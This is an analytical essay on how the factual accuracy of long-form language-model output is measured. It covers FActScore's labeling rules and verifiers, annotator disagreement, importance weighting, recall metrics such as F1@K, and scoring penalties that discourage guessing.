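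At $4 a text, with 26 to 41 claims in an average text, checking cost 10 to 15 cents a claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, spent about $7.50 a claim on a Japanese benchmark, where three professional annotators judged every claim against preselected web pages. Even at $4 a text, checking the 6,500 biographies that Min and colleagues later scored would have cost $26,000 by hand, so they built an automatic verifier for those.

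The fact-checkers followed detailed instructions, some of which affect the score in ways the formula doesn't show. Suppose a text states that a man won a Grammy in 2013, but he won an Academy Award that year instead. Under the instructions, fact-checkers reject "He won the Grammy Award" but accept "He won the Grammy Award in 2013," because the second claim adds only the year, which is correct. This rule avoids counting one mistake twice, but it counts a false sentence as correct. A verifier that checks each claim without access to the others can't apply it.

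### Scores, rarity and position

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, so the patterns behind these averages are now more useful than the averages themselves.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the rarest. Each level of rarity contained only about 37 people, and ChatGPT declined some of the prompts, so these two figures are uncertain, but a 64-point drop is far too large to be explained by the small sample. The overall score of 58.3% therefore depends on the mix of people. The sample included as many obscure people as famous ones, so the same model, with the same knowledge, would have scored higher on a list of only famous people.

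PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, still scored half as high on the rarest people as on the most prominent, although earlier researchers had found that models with retrieval stayed accurate on short questions about obscure subjects. Its citations also gave little indication of whether a sentence was supported, since they accompanied 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

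All three systems also became less accurate towards the end of a text. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which are common in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) instead favours the explanation that a model asked for a long answer runs out of facts it can reliably recall and starts to guess. In one test, a model's precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3% when it could write about both a person's early life and their career instead of only one topic. This modest gain is consistent with the model having run short of material.

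The labeling may have made the decline in the 2023 study steeper. Fact-checkers marked some claims as irrelevant because the claims elaborated on an earlier error, and such claims can only appear after that error.

### Irrelevant claims

Min and colleagues give an example from a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia. One sentence lists television programmes in which she has appeared, and it yields eight claims. The fact-checkers marked two general ones as supported: that Garcia has been in a variety of shows, and that *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party*. The other six concern three programmes:

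| Programme | Garcia appeared in it | It is a TV show |
|---|---|---|
| *ASAP* | Supported | Supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported | Irrelevant |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight claims are supported, so precision is 50%. If irrelevant claims don't count, precision is four of six, or 67%. The automatic version of FActScore has no "irrelevant" label, so a verifier that accepted both descriptions of the programmes would give 75%.

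The published human scores follow the 50% rule, as Min and colleagues' results table shows, although their formula doesn't state it. The first four figures in each row below, with refusals included, add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The last column is calculated from the others.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Published FActScore | Score without irrelevant claims |
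|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | **42.5%** | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | **58.3%** | about 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | **71.5%** | about 85% |

For PerplexityAI, dividing 64.9 by the total for all three labels (90.8) gives the published 71.5%. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of the other two systems. Dividing 64.9 by the total for supported and unsupported claims alone (76.0) gives 85.4%. The figures in the last column are approximate because the table reports averages, and an exact recalculation would remove the irrelevant claims from each text separately.

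The order of the three systems doesn't change, but the interpretation of PerplexityAI's 71.5% score does. Min and colleagues were surprised by the score because they expected a system with a search engine to do better. More than half of the missing 28.5 points came from irrelevant claims rather than claims unsupported by Wikipedia.

Whether that penalty is fair depends on why a claim is irrelevant. When someone asked for a biography of John Estes, one answer described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. Even if every claim about the actor is true, the reader learns nothing about John Estes, so a score that ignored the mix-up would be too generous. PerplexityAI often copied search results about the wrong subject. Such sentences appeared in 24.7% of its texts, compared with 1.3% of ChatGPT's and 0.5% of InstructGPT's.

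It's harder to defend the penalty for claims that elaborate on an error. The annotators' instructions include a text that wrongly gives *Always*, Steven Spielberg's 1989 film, as Brad Johnson's debut. His debut was *Nam Angels*. Annotators must reject the debut claim and mark the director and the year as irrelevant, whether or not they are true. If the next sentence adds that Johnson also appeared in *Nam Angels*, that claim is irrelevant too, because a corrected first sentence would already have mentioned the film. The passage then scores zero out of four, though its only mistake is which film came first.

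Recording relevance and support separately, as Niwa and colleagues did, is cleaner. Their annotators gave each claim one label for its truth and another for its relevance to the question, so users of the data can compute the score either way. FActScore's single label requires a choice, and the choice made in 2023 seems too harsh for claims that follow from an error.

### When support is debatable

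Two fact-checkers labelled the same biographies for a tenth of the data. Their labels matched for 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. This agreement is high, but some of it is due to chance. If these rates cover all three labels, two people labelling PerplexityAI's claims at random, in the proportions of the table above, would match about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be roughly 0.73 for PerplexityAI.

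Min and colleagues attributed 21% of the disagreements to different interpretations of the facts, 21% to subjective claims, 16% to information that Wikipedia implied without stating, and 11% to how strictly the fact-checker judged. In all of these cases, about 70% of the total, a reasonable person could have chosen either label. Another 21% were plain mistakes. The rest came from inconsistencies within Wikipedia and confusion between people with similar names.

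One disputed claim was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. His Wikipedia article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" and credits him with a patent on the metal detector, but it also mentions that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one about forty years earlier. Another was that the actor Chadwick Boseman, who produced a single music video, was a producer. Further research won't resolve these cases, since both fact-checkers may know all the facts and still disagree about what counts as an inventor or a producer.

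The fact-checkers agreed on 91% of claims overall and disagreed for a debatable reason on about 6%. If one always judged these debatable claims in the model's favour and the other always against it, their scores would differ by about six points. That would not change the ranking of the three 2023 systems, which were 13 to 16 points apart. It could reverse a two-point lead of one model over another, unless the same verifier had judged both by the same standard.

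The estimate is shaky, however, because it appears to rest on only about 19 disagreements, since all seven published percentages are multiples of one nineteenth. It also leaves out debatable claims that both annotators happened to label the same way, or that the instructions settled. For example, annotators had to accept a film as an actor's "breakthrough" if it was at least one of the important works of that career, unless Wikipedia showed others to be clearly more important. They had to reject "Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced" as misleading unless the text went on to mention that the couple remarried. Some of the high agreement therefore comes from shared rules, and a laboratory with other rules could get equally high agreement but a different score.

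FActScore's use of a single label for contradicted and unmentioned claims also makes agreement easier. In *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles, a second annotator's labels matched the majority in 63% of a sample of 100 when "refuted" and "not enough information" were separate options. With the two merged, the figure was 90%. For example, a text might claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, while the evidence mentions only a film by the English director Christopher Nolan. The evidence seems to contradict the claim, but Bale might have made another film that year. FActScore's fact-checkers don't have to choose between the two labels, because the claim is unsupported either way.

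Merging labels doesn't help with the most common dispute, which is whether the evidence goes far enough to support a claim. FActScore still depends on that judgment, because it separates supported claims from all others. In *AmbiFC* (2021), several people judged claims against sections of Wikipedia pages. They agreed completely in 63,201 cases. In 20,366 cases they were divided between "supported" and "neutral", about twice as many as between "refuted" and "neutral" (10,778). In only 6,248 cases did some people choose "supported" and others "refuted".

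Annotators disagree for similar reasons outside biographies. In nine disputed claims, Song and colleagues found misread names, long and complicated claims, a claim with "can" where the evidence had "could", and evidence that supported a claim only after a step of reasoning. Annotators can often tell which claims will be disputed. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether generated text is faithful to its source documents, agreement fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This suggests that letting annotators flag uncertain claims, and reporting those claims separately, would be an easy improvement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) does something similar for existing test sets by separating examples with debatable answers from those with wrong labels, so that verifiers aren't penalized for defensible answers.

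### When one claim matters more than the rest

Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has. An answer that gives the number as nine and then makes nineteen true statements about individual planets has a factual precision of 95%, even though it gets the question wrong. An answer that correctly gives the number as eight, and whose only error among twenty claims is the length of a day on Mars, also scores 95%.

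The planets example comes from *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, in which Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on 6,733 prompts. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer each prompt, then falsify the most important piece of information in its answer while changing as little else as possible. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, GPT-4o began its original answer by calling him a leader of the Apache, and in the altered version it called him a leader of the Sioux.

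On questions with a single correct answer, the change lowered the average FActScore from 82.6% to 76.6%. On open-ended prompts, such as requests for biographies, it lowered the average from 83.6% to 78.8%. The drops are small mostly because FActScore gives every claim in an answer equal weight. An answer to a single-answer question contained about 22 claims, so making one of them false should lower the score by four to five points, however important that claim is. The rest of the drop probably comes from claims that repeated or depended on the altered one.

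The obvious repair is to give each claim $a$ a weight $w_a$:

$$f_w(y) = \frac{\sum_{a} w_a\,\mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]}{\sum_{a} w_a}$$

With equal weights, this score is ordinary factual precision. If the number of planets weighs ten times as much as any other claim, the score of the answer that gets it wrong falls from 95% to 19/29, or 66%. At a hundred times as much, it falls to 16%. The score therefore depends largely on the weight, and there's no agreed way to choose that weight.

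To avoid choosing numbers, Wanner and colleagues have GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, then compute precision over the vital claims alone. On single-answer questions, this precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key information was altered to be false, a drop four times as large as FActScore's. Flagging any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim caught 90% of the altered answers but also 45% of the unaltered ones, so it would be a poor way to detect false answers on its own. GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, and ranked and checked the claims, so the results may partly depend on how one model rates importance.

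In *MAD-Fact* (2025), several strong models answer the same question, a program merges their claims into one list, and claims that appear in more of the answers get more weight. These weights reflect what answers usually mention, which is often but not always what matters. For example, few answers about a medicine may mention a rare side effect that a particular patient needs to know about. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses importance weights only to measure how much a text covers, and leaves factual precision as an unweighted fraction.

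Weighting every claim equally is easier to accept for biographies. Someone who asks for "a bio" hasn't said whether they care more about the birthplace or the career, and Wanner and colleagues concede that it isn't clear which claim in a biography matters most. Restricting precision to vital claims made little difference on their open-ended prompts, where the restricted score fell by 7.3 points and FActScore fell by 4.8. Min and colleagues' choice of biographies therefore makes the second assumption more plausible, as well as the first, but their study provides little evidence about how well equal weighting works for questions.

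The Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on social media. Annotators judged that 25% of the claims directly answered the question, 65% were supplementary and 9% were irrelevant. Among the claims that could be settled, the evidence refuted 22% of both the direct answers (70 of 320) and the supplementary claims (172 of 797). Over the whole collection, the error rate with every claim counted equally is therefore a fair guide to how often the direct answers were wrong. It is much less useful for deciding which individual answers to trust, since a reader with one wrong answer gets no benefit from the accuracy of the others.

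Equal weighting can also hide differences between verifiers. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the relevant web page and asked them to judge the claims. All six were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 74.1%. On direct answers, however, GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% and Sonnet 5 scored 67.0%.

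## Recall, length and declining to answer

The easiest way to get a high FActScore is to say very little. The one-claim biography "Greta Gerwig is a filmmaker" has a factual precision of 100%. Min and colleagues give a less extreme example, a short biography of Mary I of England with high precision. It covers her parents, the annulment of their marriage and her exclusion from the succession, but it leaves out how she was restored to the succession and became queen.

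This biography has low factual recall, which is the share of the facts a text should contain that it does contain. Measuring precision requires only the text and a reference, but measuring recall also requires someone to decide what the text should have included, or at least how much.

### Penalties for short texts

The FActScore package penalises texts with fewer than ten claims, which is a crude defence against very short answers. The code multiplies the precision of a text with $n < 10$ claims by $e^{1-10/n}$. A text with nine claims keeps 89% of its score, a text with five keeps 37%, and the one-claim biography of Gerwig falls from 100% to about 0.01%. Texts with ten or more claims are not penalised, so ten statements as safe as "Gerwig has made films" still score 100%. Users can change the threshold, according to the package's instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

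FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so the penalty also has no effect on them. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT's score in the human study would fall from 58.3% to 50.0%, and its lead over InstructGPT, which almost never declined, would shrink from 16 points to 8.

Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often the model declined and how many claims it made on average. In their results, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca answered every prompt, averaging about 17 claims per answer, while Vicuna answered 91% of prompts and averaged about 46. A typical Vicuna biography contained about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca. Which model is better depends on whether the reader can check the claims.

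### F1@K

Wei and colleagues combined precision and quantity into one number in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The paper introduced both SAFE and LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. Suppose an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones. Its score, as Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, also define it, uses these two quantities:

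$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

$P$ is factual precision. $R_K$ stands in for recall, with $K$ as the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. F1@K is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

If no claim is supported, the score is zero. The table compares a short answer whose claims are all supported with a long one in which a fifth of the claims are unsupported.

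| | Precision | Recall at K = 10 | F1@10 | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 supported, 0 unsupported | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 40 supported, 10 unsupported | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.63 | **0.70** |

The short answer scores higher at $K = 10$, but the long answer is ahead by $K = 13$ and far ahead at $K = 64$.

When $S \le K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(S+N+K)$. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported then raises the expected score whenever $p$ is more than half the current score. The long answer scores 0.70 at $K = 64$, so any further claim with a better than 35% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. F1@K therefore rewards a model for adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right, until it has $K$ supported claims. After that, more supported claims raise the score only by increasing precision.

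### Who should choose K?

Wei and colleagues used 64 as one value of $K$ because it was the median number of claims in the answers of the models they tested. *Beyond Precision* objects that this makes the target depend on how those models behave. If models become wordier, the target rises, though readers may not want longer answers.

Using a single $K$ for every prompt also ignores differences in how many facts each question calls for. Liu and colleagues point out that it can overstate coverage for simple questions and understate it for complicated ones. A complete answer to a simple question can also score very low. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, "eight" is complete, but with one supported claim it scores 0.03 at $K = 64$.

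Marinescu and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of prompt: 32 for biographies, 22 for questions from a history forum and 23 for questions about recent books. These values are close to the average number of claims in the answers they scored. When an answer has exactly $K$ claims, precision and recall are both $S/K$, so F1@K equals precision. F1@K therefore differs little from precision for answers of typical length, but it is lower than precision for short answers and higher for long ones.

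A better basis for $K$ would be something outside the models. For biographies, human-written ones provide a rough basis, since those that Min and colleagues scored averaged 29 claims, close to the 32 above. In general, though, $K$ expresses how much detail someone wants, so the person who will read the answers, or whoever is building a product for that person, should choose it. A benchmark has no single reader, so it would do better to publish scores at several values of $K$ than to pick one. Even a well-chosen $K$ sets only how many supported claims an answer needs, so an answer with 32 supported claims about Gerwig's films has full recall at $K = 32$, even if it never mentions that she directs them.

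### Checking an answer against a list

The alternative is to list the facts an answer should include and count how many appear. Liu and colleagues did this in FactRBench, which they published alongside VeriFact in 2025. It has 1,096 prompts from two sources.

The first 649 come from FactBench, a collection of questions that people had put to chatbots. GPT-4o removed questions too open for any list to be complete, such as one about the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, and a human check followed. To build the lists, Liu and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each question, extracted the claims with VeriFact and kept those that web searches supported. The other 447 prompts are questions posted after January 2024 on four Reddit forums about science, history, engineering and economics. Their lists come from answers written by people, at least two per question, each with more than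 35 upvotes. The paper reports an average of 71 reference facts per question for FactBench and 64 for Reddit. It also includes saved copies of the web pages used as evidence, so that later evaluators can check claims against the same material.

A reply can have perfect precision and still leave out what the user asked for. One user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. (An executive order made it official in March 2025.) Llama 3.1-70B replied that English was the de facto language but that the country had no official one. The reply's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%. The list of facts used to measure recall included the reasons the user wanted, such as concern that an official language would exclude immigrants, but the reply gave none of them.

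Liu and colleagues tested twelve models, all of them now old. The table shows eight.

| Model | Precision, all prompts | Recall, FactBench | Recall, Reddit | Helped to write the FactBench lists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 77.1% | 16.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0% | 70.7% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 69.4% | 15.9% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 76.5% | 68.4% | 13.8% | Yes |
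| Mistral-123B | 82.2% | 67.3% | 16.6% | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8% | 62.8% | 16.9% | No |
| Mistral-24B | 80.3% | 61.5% | 17.5% | No |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 71.9% | 58.0% | 14.4% | No |

Qwen2.5-32B had the highest precision of the nine open models, but Mistral-123B had higher recall overall. Within each family, larger models generally did better on both measures.

The gap between the two recall columns is more striking. Liu and colleagues warn that scores on FactBench may be inflated for the four models that helped to write its lists, but this can't explain most of the gap, because Mistral-123B contributed nothing and its recall still fell from 67% to 17%. They attribute the drop to the greater diversity of human answers, which seems right. Language models' answers tend to include the same facts, so recall against a list compiled from four models largely measures whether a fifth model's answer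 includes the usual ones. If all four left a fact out, it isn't on the list, and omitting it doesn't lower the fifth model's recall. Liu and colleagues mention that an incomplete list can make recall look too low, but it can just as easily make it look too high.

The Reddit figures have the opposite problem, because their lists pool everything in several people's answers, including asides, and no sensible reply would repeat it all. A recall of 17% may therefore be adequate, and differences of about a percentage point between models at that level are hard to interpret.

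### Weighting the facts by importance

One remedy for asides is to give them less weight. *Beyond Precision*, which Jafari, Allan and Iyyer published in April 2026, builds its lists from retrieved documents instead of from other answers:

1. A search of Wikipedia or the web returns documents relevant to the prompt.
2. A language model extracts short facts from them, using VeriScore's method, and a clustering program merges near-duplicates.
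3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the prompt) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
4. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of the two gives the fact's importance.
5. A language model decides whether the answer states or implies each fact.

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. Suppose the list for Gerwig has three facts: that she directed *Lady Bird* (importance 2), that she was born in Sacramento (1), and that she once lived on a particular street (0.25). An answer that includes only the first fact has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 62%.

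The researchers tested six models on three sets of prompts. The table gives the range of the models' unweighted scores.

| Prompts | Facts on the average list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 biographies | 11.4 | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| 200 from LongFact | 7.4 | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| 200 from LongForm, a set of varied writing tasks | 10.2 | 20–33% | 4–9% |

The paper's headline finding, that models do much better on precision than on recall, holds for biographies and LongForm. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, including GPT-4o mini (43% recall, 39% precision) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (44% and 29%).

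The absolute values need even more caution. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o mini's precision on biographies was 13%, whereas Bouchard and colleagues found 65% of its claims correct in their own set of biographies. The two studies used different prompts and graders, but a gap that large suggests that the retrieved documents were too few or too narrow to confirm most of what the model wrote. Most claims in the 2026 study were neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence. If the documents were that limited, the lists of facts drawn from them are probably incomplete too.

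Comparisons between models on the same lists are safer. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list, and had the highest recall and the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini made about five, came within two points of that recall and had the highest precision, so writing more is not the only way to raise recall. Models also covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, which an unweighted count would not show.

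### When declining pays

A model can also leave out everything by declining to answer. Declining raises its FActScore whenever its precision on that prompt would fall below its average on the others. It never raises F1@K, because a refusal has no supported claims and scores zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that nearly all influential benchmarks discourage models from declining to answer, and that this helps explain why models still invent things. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

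Their explanation begins with pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a newly pre-trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, and they go on to explain why it often doesn't.

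Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

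Now suppose a wrong answer costs $c$ points. Answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, which is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the examiner sets $c = t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

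Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model always guesses on those 40, and the other declines to answer them.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | **68** | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | **60** |
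| 75% | 3 | −28 | **60** |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | **60** |

Examiners have long used penalties like these, for example in older versions of the American SAT, and other researchers had already applied them to language models. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, so that a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it declines. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on the penalty the examiner chose. They also propose changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they argue that a separate hallucination test would have little effect if all the others continued to reward guessing.

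### Objections to the argument about guessing

The mathematics of the scoring rule is not in dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. It shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how far benchmarks shape real models. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A benchmark influences a model only if developers train towards it or use it to choose between versions. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which can favour confident and wordy answers. Neither paper measures how much hallucination the grading causes. The biographies of 2023 also fit the theory only loosely. ChatGPT declined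 about one prompt in seven when right-or-wrong grading was already normal, so some other part of its training must have encouraged it to decline.

The proposed remedy depends on models being able to act on a stated threshold. DeepSeek-V3 ignored a simpler instruction to answer only if it knew, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not adjust their answers correctly. A benchmark with penalties would expose this failure, though, and developers could then train against it. The choice of threshold is harder to justify. Ideally it would reflect the harm a mistake would do, which varies with the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues concede that working this out is impractical, and accept thresholds that may be arbitrary as long as the prompt states them.

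Their scheme also fits single questions better than long answers. It counts a biography with one false claim as an error, the same as a biography with twenty, and it has no category for an answer that hedges or leaves out only the doubtful details. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

One way to avoid the first limit is to apply the penalty to each claim, so that an answer scores $S - cN$. The answer with 10 supported claims and no errors then scores 10 at any threshold. The answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims scores 30 at a threshold of 50%, 10 at 75% and −50 at 90%. The two tie at 75% because 30 of the long answer's 40 extra claims, or 75%, are supported. This rule needs no $K$, and a reader can choose the threshold by deciding how many true statements would make up for a false one. But the score has no upper limit, so a model could still raise it by padding unless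 the examiner gave credit only for facts on a list.

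## How a model decides whether a claim is supported

Factual precision, F1@K and a penalty for each error are all computed from the same list of verdicts. Human verdicts are too expensive for scoring thousands of texts, so the verifier is usually another language model, and the accuracy of its judgments limits the accuracy of the score.

### FActScore's verifier

Min and colleagues built their verifier in 2023 to reproduce the judgments of their paid fact-checkers. For a claim such as "Gerwig was born in Sacramento", it works in four steps:

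1. A program takes the subject's page from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023 and cuts it into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. A retrieval model picks the five passages closest in meaning to the claim.
3. A language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?"
4. The program compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word, and takes the likelier one as the verdict. ChatGPT didn't disclose its probabilities, so the program looked for either word in its reply.

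The passages greatly affect the model's judgments. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without them, relying on memory, it gave them a score of 90.1%, whereas the human fact-checkers gave them 58.3%.

Even with the passages, a model may answer from prior associations. A Llama model that had the passages answered "True" to the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this error to a bias linking his name to that nationality. They added an optional second test, in which another model hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates from the text of Wikipedia how probable the hidden token is. The claim fails if the average probability is below 0.3. When the two tests are combined, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both. The second test correctly rejected the claim about Oboh.

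The table shows the FActScores that each verifier gave to the three systems in the human study. The results are historical, since all the models involved are now obsolete. "Llama" is a seven-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | **71.6%** |
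| Llama with passages and the second test | **41.1%** | **58.7%** | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2%, which is correct if the best verifier is chosen for each system (in bold). Those verifiers missed the human score by 1.4, 0.4 and 0.1 points, but no single verifier came within two points on all three systems. With the second test, Llama came close to the human score on InstructGPT and ChatGPT but was ten points too low on PerplexityAI. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to use in choosing a verifier. Min and colleagues recommend running both of their best variants and reporting how well the results correlate. Across twelve models and a set of human-written biographies, the correlation was 0.99, so the choice between them had little effect on the ranking, even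 where it changed the scores.

### Right on average, wrong on single claims

The coin toss in the table missed ChatGPT's score by 8.3 points, and Llama with passages missed it by 17.1. A coin toss can estimate the score well without reliably judging individual claims because the score is an average, in which an unsupported claim that the verifier passes cancels out a supported claim that it fails.

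To measure how well the verifiers judged individual claims, Min and colleagues gave them claims that people had prepared and computed each verifier's F1 score for finding the unsupported ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected claims that are unsupported and the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects. On ChatGPT's biographies, Llama with both tests had come within 0.4 points of the human score, but its F1 was only 70.5. ChatGPT with passages had missed the human score by 6.8 points, yet its F1 was 80.2. As a verifier, ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which raised its estimate, while Llama wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, so its errors largely offset each other. Llama's estimate of 71.6% for PerplexityAI was the closest of all, but it had an F1 of only 51.1.

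Suppose a text contains 100 claims, and the reference supports 60 of them. The two hypothetical verifiers below have F1 scores close to 70.5 and 80.2.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 48 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 28 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Wrong verdicts | 24 | **15** |
| Estimated precision (true value 60%) | **60%** | 67% |
| F1 at finding unsupported claims | 70% | **79%** |

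Verifier A misjudges 24 claims but still gets the score exactly right, because the 12 claims it wrongly passes offset the 12 it wrongly fails. Verifier B makes fewer mistakes but overestimates the score by seven points. B is clearly better for highlighting doubtful claims for a reader, because 4 of the 33 claims it would highlight are actually supported, compared with 12 of 40 for A.

A's perfect score also depends on the mix of claims. If $s$ is the true share of supported claims, $a$ is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier passes, and $b$ is the share of supported claims that it fails, the estimated score is

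$$\hat{s} = s(1-b) + (1-s)\,a$$

For A, $a$ is 30% and $b$ is 20%. If a better model wrote texts with 90% of their claims supported and a worse one wrote texts with 20% supported, A's estimates would be 75% and 40%. A would still rank the models correctly, but it would halve every gap between them. This may partly explain why Llama with both tests gave such a low estimate for PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems, though a verifier's error rates can also change with the style of the text. An evaluator can measure $a$ and $b$ by checking a sample by hand, and solve the equation for $s$.

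*Averaging Bias* (2026) studies whether summaries are faithful to their source documents. For each of four test sets, the researchers calculated how often a judge model could be wrong about single sentences before their conclusions would fail. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3-32B, the best judge, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the test set. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%, on a test set where the limit was 32%. The conclusions therefore hold, but a user who acted on single verdicts from the weaker judge could be misled more than a quarter of the time.

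To find out why individual verdicts go wrong, Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes ChatGPT made when given five passages per claim. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. Checking that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, can require reading a whole page. In another 17%, other passages distracted the model from the right one. The model simply misjudged the right passage in only one case (3%).

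### SAFE: searching the web

If verifiers fail mostly for lack of evidence, an obvious remedy is to let them look further. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention the director, so FActScore's verifier rejects the claim, although the film's own page confirms it. Wei and colleagues' SAFE can avoid this mistake by searching Google instead of a fixed encyclopaedia. After splitting an answer into claims, a language model handles each one as follows:

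1. It rewrites the claim to stand alone.
2. It drops the claim if it is irrelevant to the question.
3. It writes a search query and collects the results, five times by default.
4. It reasons from the collected results to a verdict.

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE against labels from Min and colleagues' fact-checkers. According to The Decoder, SAFE and the fact-checkers gave the same label to 72% of 16,011 claims. On 100 of the claims where they differed, SAFE was right 76 times and the fact-checkers 19 times, leaving five where presumably neither was right. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports that the 100 claims were a random sample. Wei and colleagues appear to have decided for themselves which side was right, since neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*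 mentions an outside judge.

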